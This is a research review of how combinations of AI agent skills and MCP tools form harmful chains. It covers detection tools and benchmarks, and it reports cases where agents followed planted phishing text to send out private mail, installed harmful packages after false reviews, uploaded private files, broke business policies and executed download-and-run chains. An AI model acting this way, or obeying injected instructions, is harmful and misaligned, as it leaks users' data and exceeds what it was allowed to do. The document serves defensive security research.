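The simplest method combines the capabilities of two skills and checks the combined set against a list of forbidden combinations. Wang and colleagues built a program called SkillReact to do this for skills from the ClawHub marketplace. It uses eight capability labels: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, receiving data from it, reading environment variables (settings that often include access keys), starting programs, using credentials, and reading system information.

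SkillReact assigns the labels by searching each skill's instructions and code for fixed text patterns. One match in either is enough to assign a label. For example, a web address in the code or the phrase "call an API" in the instructions marks a skill as able to send data over the network.

The count then went as follows:

1. The team tried to download all 5,128 entries that its crawler found and obtained 1,520 skills.
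2. SkillReact flagged 869 of them (57.2%) because they matched a forbidden combination by themselves. The other 651 passed.
3. Those 651 skills form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs.
4. In 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%, the two skills together matched at least one forbidden combination.

Step 2 removes more than half of the skills, including every skill that can both read files and send data. The 22.25% therefore includes only pairs in which each skill would pass the same policy if checked alone.

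| Forbidden combination | Capabilities | Flagged pairs | Judged real, out of 20 checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send data | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment, send data | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Use credentials, send data | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, send data | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, send data | 2,968 | 3 |
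| Privilege escalation | Read environment, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Send data, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Use credentials, send data, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Receive data, start programs | 56 | 1 |

The pairs in the table add up to 78,878 rather than 47,075 because some pairs match more than one combination. For example, every pair that matches the lethal trifecta also matches data exfiltration and credential theft. Wang and colleagues call each match between a pair and a combination a pair-pattern hit.

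### From 22% of pairs to about 4%

Many of the labels are wrong, which is one reason not to conclude that more than a fifth of these pairs are dangerous. For example, a skill that advertises "no API keys needed" can get the credentials label even though it lacks that capability. When Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel 50 skills, its labels agreed with SkillReact's only slightly better than chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.17 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For file reading, the kappa was 0.03.

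Correct labels can also lead to false alarms. Many skills read files and many send data, so an expense tracker and a messaging skill are flagged as a forbidden pair regardless of their purpose. The combination of reading files and sending data appears in 71.6% of the flagged pairs, and the auditor judged only 2 of the 20 sampled cases to be real.

To find out how many hits were real, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 of them, 20 for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 marked each hit, and a human auditor then made the final decision. A hit counted as real if both skills had the capabilities in question and the harm was plausible. The auditor accepted 39 of the 200. After weighting each combination by its share of all hits, they estimate that 18.2% of hits are real (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

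This percentage applies to hits, and turning it into a share of pairs takes another step:

0.182 × 78,878 ≈ 14,400 real hits
0.182 × 22.25% ≈ 4.05% of pairs, or about 8,600 pairs

The second line assumes that a pair's hits are either all real or all false, and that pairs with several hits are no more likely to be dangerous than pairs with one. If one pair has three real hits and another has one false hit, 75% of the hits are real but only 50% of the pairs are dangerous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real risks may cluster in this way, so the true share of dangerous pairs could be below 4%. It could also be as high as about 6.8% if every real hit belonged to a different pair.

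The estimate depends heavily on a few judgements. Data exfiltration makes up 42.7% of all hits, so if the auditor had accepted four of those 20 cases instead of two, the overall figure would have been about 22.5% instead of 18.2%. The only auditor saw both models' verdicts before deciding and never overruled them in the 159 cases where they agreed. The models may have been right each time, or their verdicts may have influenced the auditor. Wang and colleagues recommend a second auditor who decides without seeing the models' verdicts.

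Even 4% would matter to someone who installs many skills. A user who picked 20 of the 651 skills at random would have 190 pairs and could expect about eight of them to be dangerous. But users do not choose skills at random, and the study has no data on which ones they install together. "Dangerous" here means only that harm is plausible. The team ran separate trials with several models to see whether they would carry it out.

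### Sorting tools by their role in an attack

An analyser can label tools by the roles they could play in one particular attack, rather than by their general capabilities. *Parasites in the Toolchain* looked for tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. A language model assigned these roles from each tool's name, description and input schema, and three reviewers checked the results. Of 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, 5,666 appeared to have at least one of the roles.

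The researchers then ran the tools and confirmed a role for 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of the total, on 370 servers. The drop from 5,666 does not mean that the other tools were harmless, because about 30% of the servers needed account tokens that were hard to obtain and others would not run reliably.

The 8.7% measures how common the individual capabilities are, not their combinations. The 487 tools that bring in text, 406 that read private data and 190 that send data can form more than 37 million three-tool chains. The researchers built ten of these chains and tested each one ten times with hostile text on a page or in an email. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a music collection. The researchers attribute its failure to the weak relationship between these tools, which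 the role labels do not record.

Invariant Labs designed its toxic flow analysis for the tools a user has installed. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The analyser first builds a graph of the agent's possible sequences of tool calls, marking how trustworthy each tool's output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether the tool could send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would break a security rule. It can also use records from agents already in operation.

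Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak flow needs the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. A destructive flow needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do permanent damage, such as deleting files or sending money. Checking for destructive flows would catch some attacks that a search for the lethal trifecta would miss because they leak no data.

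The current version of the scanner, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, finds the agents, MCP servers and skills on a computer and analyses them together, so it reports combinations that the user actually has. It has to start any local servers to read their tools' descriptions, and Snyk therefore advises scanning untrusted ones in a sandbox. The announcements give no error rates for toxic flows. False alarms are likely to be a problem, since an ordinary mailbox that can receive and send fills all three roles in the leak rule by itself.

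Coarse risk labels can also make the skills in a marketplace look more connected than they are. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,500 ClawHub skills and linked them by their risk labels. The high-risk skills formed a single connected network, which Guo and colleagues interpret as evidence that the risk is systemic. But coarse labels could produce the same result. If the analyser links every skill that outputs untrusted text to every skill that accepts text, it will connect most of the marketplace, whether or not an agent could pass anything along those links.

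### Checking whether a handoff is possible

Li and colleagues built KnotScryer to remove links that an agent could not use. It begins with a summary of each skill: what data the skill takes in and puts out, where the data comes from, how sensitive it is, who can see it, and what the skill does with it. KnotScryer then draws a link from an output *o* of one skill to an input *i* of another only if four conditions hold:

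handoff(o, i) ⇔ compatible(o, i) and observable(o) and controllable(i) and evidenced(o, i)

- Compatible means that the input accepts the output's type of data. A table lists permitted conversions, such as using a web address as text.
- Observable means that the agent can see the output. One security skill writes its results to a local log that the agent doesn't see, so they cannot start a handoff.
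- Controllable means that the agent can supply the input. One skill in the study needs a login token that the agent cannot provide, so no other skill's output can set it off.
- Evidenced means that the skills' files support the claims that the output is visible and the input is controllable. A guess from a vague description is not enough.

A link shows only that data could pass between two skills. Passing a document to a summariser satisfies all four conditions but is usually harmless. KnotScryer therefore searches the graph with four policies. Each policy defines where to start, what must not happen, and what makes a path safe.

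| Policy | The path starts with | It must not reach | What makes it safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data, or data derived from it | An unauthorised transmission | Removing the sensitive parts, declassifying the data or explicit authorisation |
| Indirect prompt injection | Untrusted outside content | The agent's context or the execution of a task | Cleaning the content or isolating it |
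| Code execution | Code or commands | A command line or the execution of a task | Explicit authorisation |
| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | Memory, settings or other stored state | Cleaning the content or permission to write |

For example, one skill might read a user's Outlook mail and another might send email to any address. Under the data exfiltration policy, the search starts at the first skill's output because mail is private. It follows a link from there to the second skill's message text, which the agent can fill in. The second skill sends the message without requiring explicit authorisation, so the search reports a violation. If the skill had required it, KnotScryer would have marked the path as safe and stopped following it.

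KnotScryer then checks the path by placing an artificial marker at its start and replaying it to see whether the marker reaches the forbidden operation. The replay uses the graph rather than the real skills, so it can expose a gap in the path but not a mistake in a skill's summary. Next, a language model judges whether one plausible task could lead an agent through the whole chain. The model can reject chains or lower their ratings but cannot add new ones.

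### What KnotScryer found and what it probably missed

Li and colleagues ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, and it reported 612 chains. They then tested every chain with three agent frameworks (Hermes, OpenClaw and OpenCode) and three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1). On average across the nine pairings, 79.2% of the chains worked. GPT-5.5 had both the lowest rate, 51.1% in OpenClaw, and the highest, 96.9% in OpenCode. OpenClaw passes some calls through a gateway and blocks certain network requests, which may explain part of the difference.

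In each test, the researchers planted hostile content where the first skill would read it, then gave the agent a general task that used that skill. They allowed up to two attempts and counted the chain as working if either succeeded. Li and colleagues call the results lower bounds because more attempts might have exposed more working chains. However, the results overstate how often a single attempt would succeed. Because the hostile content was already in place when each test began, the results also do not measure how often users of these skills come to harm.

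In a demonstration with the two email skills, an attacker used a phishing message to ask the agent for audit-related mail and named the skill to send it with. The user had asked the agent only to check the mail and "handle what's needed", but the agent sent out contract amounts and vendor names. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused to send anything. This is good evidence that the leak depended on having both skills, although it is a single case.

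The evidence that single-skill scanners cannot find these chains is weaker. Li and colleagues compared the 612 chains with results from a Cisco scanner. The scanner rated every skill safe in 84 chains (13.7%) and flagged at least one skill in 522. Li and colleagues correctly note that a warning about one skill does not reveal the chain, but a user who avoided every flagged skill would also have avoided most of the chains.

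The team also compared KnotScryer with two simpler methods on 1,062 popular skills. One, modelled on SkillProbe, matched risk labels and produced 829,462 links, while the other matched data types and produced 1,047,207. KnotScryer reported 13 chains from the same skills, and all 13 worked with GLM-5.1 in at least one framework. The team tested a random sample of 500 links from each simpler method, and the links worked in 16.5% and 18.2% of tests, respectively.

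These figures are strong evidence that KnotScryer is precise, but they also suggest its recall is poor. Even in OpenCode, where the simpler methods did worst, 8 of the 500 sampled label links worked. At that rate, about 13,000 of the 829,462 links would work. The sample is small and some links may be near duplicates, but the true number is very unlikely to be close to 13.

In another experiment, the team dropped the requirement that the agent can see the output. KnotScryer then reported 126 chains from the popular skills, and 40% of the tests on them succeeded. That is about 50 working chains per framework, compared with at most 13 under the full rules. Li and colleagues do not claim to find every chain, and they say that recall cannot be measured because the full set of exploitable chains is unknown. A marketplace could use KnotScryer to get a short list of combinations that deserve attention,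 but a combination is not necessarily safe because KnotScryer did not report it.

### Reading the tools' code

A tool's description can omit what the tool does, so analysing its code is more exact. Taint analysis, a standard technique for this, follows data through a program from a source, where untrusted or private data enters, to a sink, where its arrival does harm. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) applies it to MCP tools one at a time, tracing data from a request to a sensitive operation and from outside content to the text the tool returns. But it can't trace the data further once the text reaches the model, because no code determines which tool the model will call next.

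Zha and colleagues use a language model to fill this gap. Their program, SCAN-MCP, works in five stages:

1. It finds the code that runs when an agent calls each tool, and extracts that code along with the local functions it uses.
2. A language model lists the tool's sources and sinks and cites the lines of code that support them.
3. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could produce something the second uses, or create a condition the second needs.
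4. Fixed rules keep a chain only if it starts with untrusted input, ends in a dangerous operation, passes data between tools at least once, and has no more than four tools, with none repeated.
5. The model writes a proposed demonstration and states what effect it should have. The chain then counts as a report.

Stage 3 can detect links that pass through files, databases and browser state but never through the agent's context, which KnotScryer does not cover. In one example, a browser-automation server had separate tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file. A chain of these tools opened an attacker's page, clicked its file selector and uploaded a private file from the computer. The vendor at first considered the problem outside its security scope, but fixed it about two weeks later by changing how the upload tool handled file paths.

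SCAN-MCP analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved chains of tools. Grouping similar reports reduces the number of chains to 6,848. These reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities. To check their quality, Zha and colleagues sampled 100 servers, for which SCAN-MCP had produced 20 chain reports. Analysts reproduced the stated effect in 19 of the 20 in an isolated virtual machine.

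The sample does not justify applying its 19/20 confirmation rate to all 8,422 chain reports, which would give about 8,000 vulnerabilities. The 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers, so they are not independent. The sample also had only 0.2 chain reports per server, compared with 0.83 in the full collection, and none of its reports came from servers with 50 or more tools, which produced 30.9% of all reports. Nobody has tested whether SCAN-MCP is as accurate on those large servers, where it has to check many more pairs.

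Confirmation is also narrower here than in KnotScryer's tests. The analysts called the tools themselves, in the reported order, so the 19 cases show that the sequences do harm when run. In path risk, this is evidence about *q* but not about *a*, the probability that an agent follows the chain.

SCAN-MCP joins tools only within one server. It would miss both the leak between WebPilot and Zapier and the calendar event that reached Desktop Commander, because the tools in those cases came from different suppliers. Zha and colleagues leave chains across servers to future work. Including these chains would greatly increase the number of tool pairs and require data on which servers people use together.

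SCAN-MCP's filters, like KnotScryer's conditions, improve precision but reduce recall. Without the filters, SCAN-MCP reported 96 chains on the sample, and analysts confirmed 27. With them, it reported 20, of which 19 were real, so the filters removed 68 unconfirmed reports and eight real chains. Given only the raw code, the same language model reported eight chains, six of them real. Three existing scanners, which examine tools individually, reported none.

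### Why the rates cannot be compared

The studies' headline percentages have different denominators and different tests of what counts as real.

| Study | Result | What had to happen for a case to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 18.2% of pair-pattern hits | A person judged the harm plausible |
| Li and colleagues | 79.2% of reported chains, on average | An agent followed the chain within two attempts after reading planted text |
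| Zha and colleagues | 19 of 20 sampled chain reports | An analyst called the tools in order and saw the effect |
| *Parasites in the Toolchain* | 8.7% of tools | A single tool performed a risky function when run |

SkillReact flags every forbidden union and leaves the auditor to remove the false alarms, while KnotScryer discards most candidates before anyone tests them. KnotScryer's 79.2%, compared with SkillReact's 18.2%, therefore does not show that chains between skills are four times as common as the SkillReact audit indicated. A method that reported only its single most certain chain could score 100%. Type matching also scored 18.2% in KnotScryer's comparison, but its match with the SkillReact figure is a coincidence.

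The collections also differ. Skills are mostly written instructions, while MCP tools are functions in code. ClawHub had already screened the skills that Li and colleagues used, whereas Zha and colleagues took servers from GitHub and four public marketplaces between April and July 2025. A fair comparison would run every method on the same installed sets and test a sample of each method's reports the same way. Li and colleagues come closest to this, but they tested their own versions of the simpler methods.

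None of the four studies examined the extensions that real users have installed together, so their rates don't show how likely an ordinary agent is to contain a dangerous combination.

### What all the methods miss

Analysers limit the length of chains because the number of possible chains grows quickly with length. SCAN-MCP stops at four tools, SkillReact checks pairs, and KnotScryer limits the depth of its search and the number of links from each output. Rules based on tools' roles can ignore length, because a leak needs access to private data and a way to send it out, however many tools lie in between. But these rules miss roles that only a combination of tools creates, as when writing files and running approved commands together give an agent network access.

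Any analyser that relies on text is less reliable when tool descriptions are vague or wrong. If a description says only that a tool "syncs your workspace", a reader cannot tell whether it sends files to an outside server. Guo and colleagues compare each skill's documented behaviour with what its code does, and cite an earlier study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had undocumented high-risk operations. Reading code helps, but it also has gaps. SCAN-MCP left out 9,654 tools (10.7%) because it could not match them to their code, and it does not look inside third-party libraries.

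Tools can change after the analysis. Invariant Labs' scanner warns when a tool's description differs from an earlier scan, which may mean that a supplier has replaced a harmless tool with a malicious one. This check does not detect changes to the code on the supplier's server if the description stays the same. The scanner also flags skills that fetch instructions or code from the web while they run, but the fetched content can change after the scan.

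Xie and colleagues point out that the links between skills also depend on the user's task. An analyser that runs before the task is known must either include every connection that might arise and raise false alarms, or guess which ones will arise and miss some dangerous combinations.

Some harmful chains contain no forbidden capability. In the expense report that revealed a job search, every tool did what the user had allowed. When an agent reads "appears documented" as approval for a payment, the payment skill works normally. An analyser could flag every set of installed skills that includes both a checking skill and an approval skill, but it would also flag most companies' ordinary payment process.

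## How often agents carry out a harmful chain

Risky combinations of skills do harm only if a model uses them. Researchers have measured how often this happens by installing them in test agents, giving the agents a task and recording what they do. The rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and whether the request asked for the harm.

### Acting on a target that another skill found

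SCR-Bench, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, covers capability flow, trust transfer and authorisation confusion. To test capability flow, in which one skill finds a target and a second skill acts on it, Xie and colleagues ran nine models on 150 cases in a mock environment. The second skill changed things such as file permissions, device settings and scheduled programs. Each model attempted every case five times under each of five conditions.

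| Condition | Harmful runs, average of nine models |
| --- | --- |
| Control | 0% |
| Finding skill only | 0% |
| Acting skill only | 1.4% |
| Both skills, neutral wording | 33.6% |
| Both skills, explicit wording | 35.9% |

The neutral wording described an ordinary task, while the explicit wording instructed the agent to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other.

The jump from 1.4% to 33.6% is less striking than it looks because the scoring requires one skill to act on a target that the other found, which runs with a single skill could hardly do. The 33.6% is more informative by itself, since it shows that models often join two skills into a harmful chain without being told to.

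That average depends heavily on two models. DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of runs with neutral wording and MiniMax-M2.7 in 75.5%, while the other seven models averaged 19.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 never caused harm, and Opus 4.6 did in 1.3% of runs, no more often than with the acting skill alone (1.7%).

A model might have a low harm rate because it declines to act or because it doesn't detect that the two skills can be combined. The explicit wording includes this connection, yet Opus 4.5 caused harm in only 0.7% of runs with that wording and Opus 4.6 in 4.1%, so missing the connection was probably not the main reason for their low rates.

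A newer model can cause harm more often than an older one. With neutral wording, GPT-5.4 caused harm in 4.4% of runs and its successor, GPT-5.5, in 48.1%. *CompoSkill* (2026), which tested risky chains of three skills, also found that GPT-5.4 formed them less often than the other models tested.

### Trusting a review, or taking advice as approval

Xie and colleagues tested trust transfer by giving five models 401 opportunities each to install harmful packages from a simulated marketplace. Without an endorsement, four of the models never installed one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so 22 times (5.5%). After a favourable report from a review skill, the models' average installation rate rose from 1.1% to 83.9%.

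The 83.89% in the paper's introduction is the mean of five very uneven results, though the introduction presents it as a level that most of the models exceeded. Four models installed the package in at least 96.5% of trials, and Opus 4.6 did so in 25.2%. The tables in the main text and the appendix give the same figures.

The published results cover only harmful packages, so they don't show whether the agents would also have refused harmless packages that nobody had reviewed. If they would have, the agents were using the review as intended, and the fault lay in the false report. The risk to a user also depends on how often a real review skill approves a harmful package. If it wrongly approved 1% of harmful packages, an agent that installed every package it approved and no others would install 1% of the harmful ones.

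The evidence on authorisation confusion is weaker, because risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0% with a task description alone, without advice from another skill. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 71.8%, which is relative; the absolute rise is 11.3 percentage points.

In a further test in the appendix, one skill passed plain findings to the decision, without strong advice. Only 52 of the 118 cases met the stricter requirements for this test.

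| What the agent had before deciding | Risky approvals in the 52 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Unrelated context | 14.6% |
| A description of the related task | 35.1% |
| Plain findings from another skill | 18.4% |
| Strongly worded advice from another skill | 39.6% |

Agents approved about half as many risky requests after reading another skill's plain findings as after reading only a task description. Xie and colleagues conclude that the strength of the advice matters. The result also suggests that connecting a checking skill to an approval decision does little by itself to increase risky approvals.

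Across the three mechanisms, the same model can be careful in one test and careless in another:

| Model | Capability flow, neutral wording | Trust transfer, after endorsement | Risky approvals, from unrelated context to strong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% to 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% to 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% to 7.3% |
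| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | Not tested | 2.9% to 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% to 35.0% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | Not tested | 20.1% to 52.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | Not tested | 10.5% to 17.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% to 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | Not tested | 26.9% to 43.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | Not tested | Not tested | 47.3% to 88.4% |

Opus 4.5 has the best result on capability flow but ties for the worst on trust transfer. A company that chose it based only on its capability flow result would have no protection against a false endorsement.

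### Asking for the harm outright

Wang and colleagues, who built the SkillReact analyser, also tested whether models would carry out the combinations it flags. In their main trials, the user directly asked the agent to download a program and run it. The agent's instructions included the text of two real skills that together match the "dropper" combination. The team used Anthropic's coding agent with permission checks switched off, and tested each of three skill pairs three times per model.

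Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the whole chain of commands in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other. Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times. The team recorded the commands each model issued but did not establish whether any program arrived or ran.

In an earlier, larger set of trials on 13 pairs, Haiku 4.5 issued the whole chain in 36 of 39 trials and only the download in the other three. All 13 pairs included the same popular note-taking skill, so the result may not hold for other pairs.

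The models ranked differently in another set of trials, where the team described pairs of capabilities in the abstract instead of supplying real skills, and included data theft as well as droppers. Sonnet 4.6 attempted a forbidden action in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 27. The way a test presents the skills can therefore change which model looks safer. In the 27 trials where the harmful instruction arrived by prompt injection, no model attempted the action.

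The trials with Haiku 4.5 do not show that the combination of skills caused the harm, since the user had asked for the harmful result. To test whether it did, Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. They ran this control three times on each of six models from other companies.

| Installed skills | Runs in which the model complied, out of 18 |
| --- | --- |
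| None | 17 |
| The note-taking skill only | 12 |
| Its partner only | 11 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 |
| The risky pair | 11 |

Models complied most often with no skills installed, and they complied no more often with the risky pair of skills than with an unrelated pair. With only 18 runs per row, the difference between 11 and 12 is not meaningful, and even the difference between 12 and 17 is uncertain. Wang and colleagues conclude that the explicit request and the model's disposition affected compliance more than the pair of skills did.

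The control did not include any Claude models, so it can't show whether Haiku 4.5 would have behaved the same way without the skills. The six models in the control also had no tools and could only answer in text. A model that writes out a harmful command has shown it is willing to help, but it might behave differently when the command would actually run.

### How wording and the choice of skills change the result

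In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou and colleagues varied both the request and the pair of skills. They chose eight harmful outcomes, such as leaking passwords or leaving a hidden way into a computer, and selected 70 pairs of unmodified public skills for each outcome. They counted a pair as successful only if the harmful outcome occurred in the sandbox.

The requests had four levels of wording. For password leaks, they ran as follows:

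- The strictly benign request asked the agent to list which settings in a file were missing.
- The ambiguous request asked for a general assessment of whether the settings were ready for use.
- The facilitated request asked the agent to review the file and then use the messaging skill to test a connection to an outside address.
- The explicit request asked the agent to send the whole file to that address.

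With the facilitated wording, the harmful outcome occurred for 27.9% of pairs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% on GPT-4o-mini. Leaked login keys account for much of GPT-4o-mini's average. GPT-4o-mini leaked them for 42.9% of the relevant pairs, while the other seven outcomes averaged about 5%. The harmful outcome generally occurred more often as the wording became more explicit, although Zhou and colleagues published the comparison across all four levels only as a chart.

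The most useful result for judging combinations comes from the strictly benign wording, under which the team compared three ways of choosing the pairs:

| How the team chose the pairs | Pairs that produced the harmful outcome |
| --- | --- |
| For complementary capabilities | 17.0% |
| For relevance to the harmful outcome | 7.1% |
| At random | 3.1% |

Random pairs often lacked one of the functions that the harm required, so their 3.1% rate is a rough estimate of how often the harm occurs without a suitable combination. The difference of about 14 percentage points between random and complementary pairs is fairly good evidence that the combination itself matters. The evidence would be stronger if the team had also reported runs with one skill or none.

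It is hard to explain why 21.4% of complementary pairs leaked passwords under the strictly benign request, which mentions no outside address. The paper's worked example describes how the two skills could pass the data along, but not why an agent given such a limited request would do so. The paper also describes success under benign wording as low, which conflicts with the much higher success rate after the skills were modified.

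In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents business tasks in which a policy limited what the agents could do. For the first experiment, they wrote 60 requests that named several public skills. Agents broke the policy in 41 of 60 runs when all the named skills were available, and in 5 when only one was. Agents completed 55 tasks in each condition, so those with one skill did not break the policy less often simply because they got less done.

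But some of these requests asked for the forbidden step. In one example, the user asked the agent to use one skill to assess a job candidate, another to work out the next stage and a third to update the hiring system. The agent moved the candidate to a final interview without the required authorisation. Combining the skills made this possible, but the user had also asked for the update, so the example partly tests whether an agent will put a policy above an instruction.

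The second experiment avoided this problem. Its 288 requests covered recruiting, finance, IT and general business. They described what the user wanted without mentioning skills, and the agent chose from a collection of 49 to 73 skills. Five models in three agent frameworks made 4,320 runs, and 35.0% of the runs broke the policy. GPT-5.6 broke it in about 20% of runs in two of the frameworks, while DeepSeek-V4 broke it in 52.4% of runs in one framework.

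This 35.0% is the closest figure to ordinary use in any of these studies, but it is not a rate of harmful chains. An agent can also break a policy with one skill or with its built-in tools, and the experiment had no runs with a single skill or none to measure how often that happens. Adding skills did not always increase violations. When Zheng and colleagues added randomly chosen harmless skills in one framework, the rate fell from 31.9% to 26.4%, although they tried only one random selection. Adding a few skills designed to exploit the existing ones raised the rate considerably.

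The number of violations also depends on whether the agent knows the rules. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which did not test combinations, Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in over 98% of the risky tasks when it didn't have the policy and in 13% to 15% when it did. A high violation rate can therefore reflect missing instructions as much as a dangerous set of tools.

### Willingness and opportunity

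The SkillReact control appears to contradict the other experiments. Adding a risky pair of skills did not make models more likely to comply, whereas in SCR-Bench nearly all of the harm occurred when both skills were present.

| Experiment | What the user asked for | Comparison | Harmful or compliant runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | The harmful act itself | No skills, then a risky pair | 94%, then 61% |
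| Xie and colleagues, capability flow | An ordinary task | Acting skill only, then both skills | 1.4%, then 33.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | An ordinary task | Random pairs, then complementary pairs | 3.1%, then 17.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, first experiment | A business task that named the skills | One skill, then several | 8%, then 68% |

The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A request to download a program and run it already gives the agent the goal and the order of the steps. The skills add little to what the agent can do, especially for a coding agent that already has a command line, so such a test measures only whether the model complies.

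Testing agents on ordinary tasks can show whether combining tools creates an opportunity for harm. These tasks contain no harmful goal, so any harm must come from what the tools return and how the model connects them. The SkillReact control provides little evidence on this because it included no ordinary tasks.

A model's willingness to carry out a harmful chain probably limits harm from both explicit and neutrally worded requests. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 complied with the explicit request in all nine of their SkillReact trials, and SCR-Bench recorded harm from DeepSeek-V4 in 91.5% of runs with neutral wording. GLM-5.1 complied in three of nine SkillReact trials and caused harm in 25.5% of the SCR-Bench runs. Two model families are too few to establish a pattern.

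A model's willingness to refuse also helps less when nothing in the task looks harmful. The six models that Qiao and colleagues tested disclosed a private conclusion in 88.6% of innocent tasks, far more often than most models completed a harmful action in SCR-Bench. A model can decline a distinct step such as changing someone's file permissions, but an extra sentence that discloses a private conclusion in a report is easy to mistake for helpful detail.

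An experiment could more clearly separate agents' willingness to carry out a harmful chain from their opportunity to do so. It would give the same models real tools and test an ordinary request and an explicitly harmful one, each with no skills, one skill, an unrelated pair of skills and a risky pair. None of these studies includes all of those conditions.

### From test results to ordinary use

All of these rates come from situations that researchers arranged. Nobody has measured how often a user's real tasks combine two skills as the capability-flow cases do. If, hypothetically, one in 200 did, a model that caused harm in 33.6% of such cases would do so in about 17 of every 10,000 tasks.

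The 79.2% success rate for KnotScryer's chains has the same limitation. Rates can be even higher when the user is the attacker. In *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who knew the agent's tools and data succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight agents. In *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a malicious user who adapted to the agent's replies succeeded with harmful tool chains in 73.3% to 96.3% of attempts, depending on the model. These figures come from deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm by accident.

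Mock environments could bias the results in either direction. A model may take more risks if it can tell that the files and accounts are not real, or it may be more careful because it suspects a test. Real agents also often ask the user before they run a command or send a message, but Wang and colleagues turned these checks off. However, real sessions can be much longer than these tests, which gives a chain more chances to form.

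The experiments also count different events. The SkillReact trials measured only whether the agent issued the commands. SCR-Bench and *Runaway Reaction* counted a chain only if it caused a harmful change in the test environment, so their rates combine the two parts of path risk, whether the agent follows the chain and whether the chain then does harm. A model with a rate of 30% might follow every chain and do harm in 30% of them, or follow 30% and do harm every time. A developer would need to know which, because better-protected targets would help in the first case and a more cautious model in the second.

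Most of the models in these studies already have successors, and the results do not support a simple forecast of how newer models will behave. Harm from capability flow increased about elevenfold between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while installations of endorsed harmful packages fell by three quarters between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 broke the policy about 20% of the time in two frameworks, and in both it had the lowest violation rate of the five models.

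No published test of harmful combinations appears to cover models released since September 2026. The closest evidence is *MultiVerse* (November 2026), a benchmark of general tool use that includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, 70.0%. Across the 12 models, 30.6% of the failed attempts at tasks with detailed instructions achieved the required outcome but broke a rule about how to do the work. In tasks where the agent needed information that only the user had, 29.5% of attempts ended without the agent asking for it. *MultiVerse* did not test whether either behavior leads to harm, but both could matter when an agent must decide whether it may pass one tool's result to another.

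## Limiting which tools can act together

Before an agent starts, the person setting it up can prevent it from combining capabilities that are dangerous together. This stops a harmful chain from completing even if the model doesn't refuse, and models' willingness to refuse varied widely in tests. But these limits also block useful chains, because legitimate tasks often need the same capabilities as attacks.

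### The Rule of Two

The simplest limit is to remove one part of the lethal trifecta. An agent that reads private files and strangers' email cannot leak the files if it has no way to send anything out. But this only prevents leaks. It would not have stopped the attack in which a calendar entry led Claude to run an attacker's program, because that attack did not need to send any data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, covers both kinds of harm. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

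- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs a person to approve its actions or some other reliable check.

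The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, explains that browser code should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

The case for a fixed rule is that filters have performed badly against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one (described in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of them.

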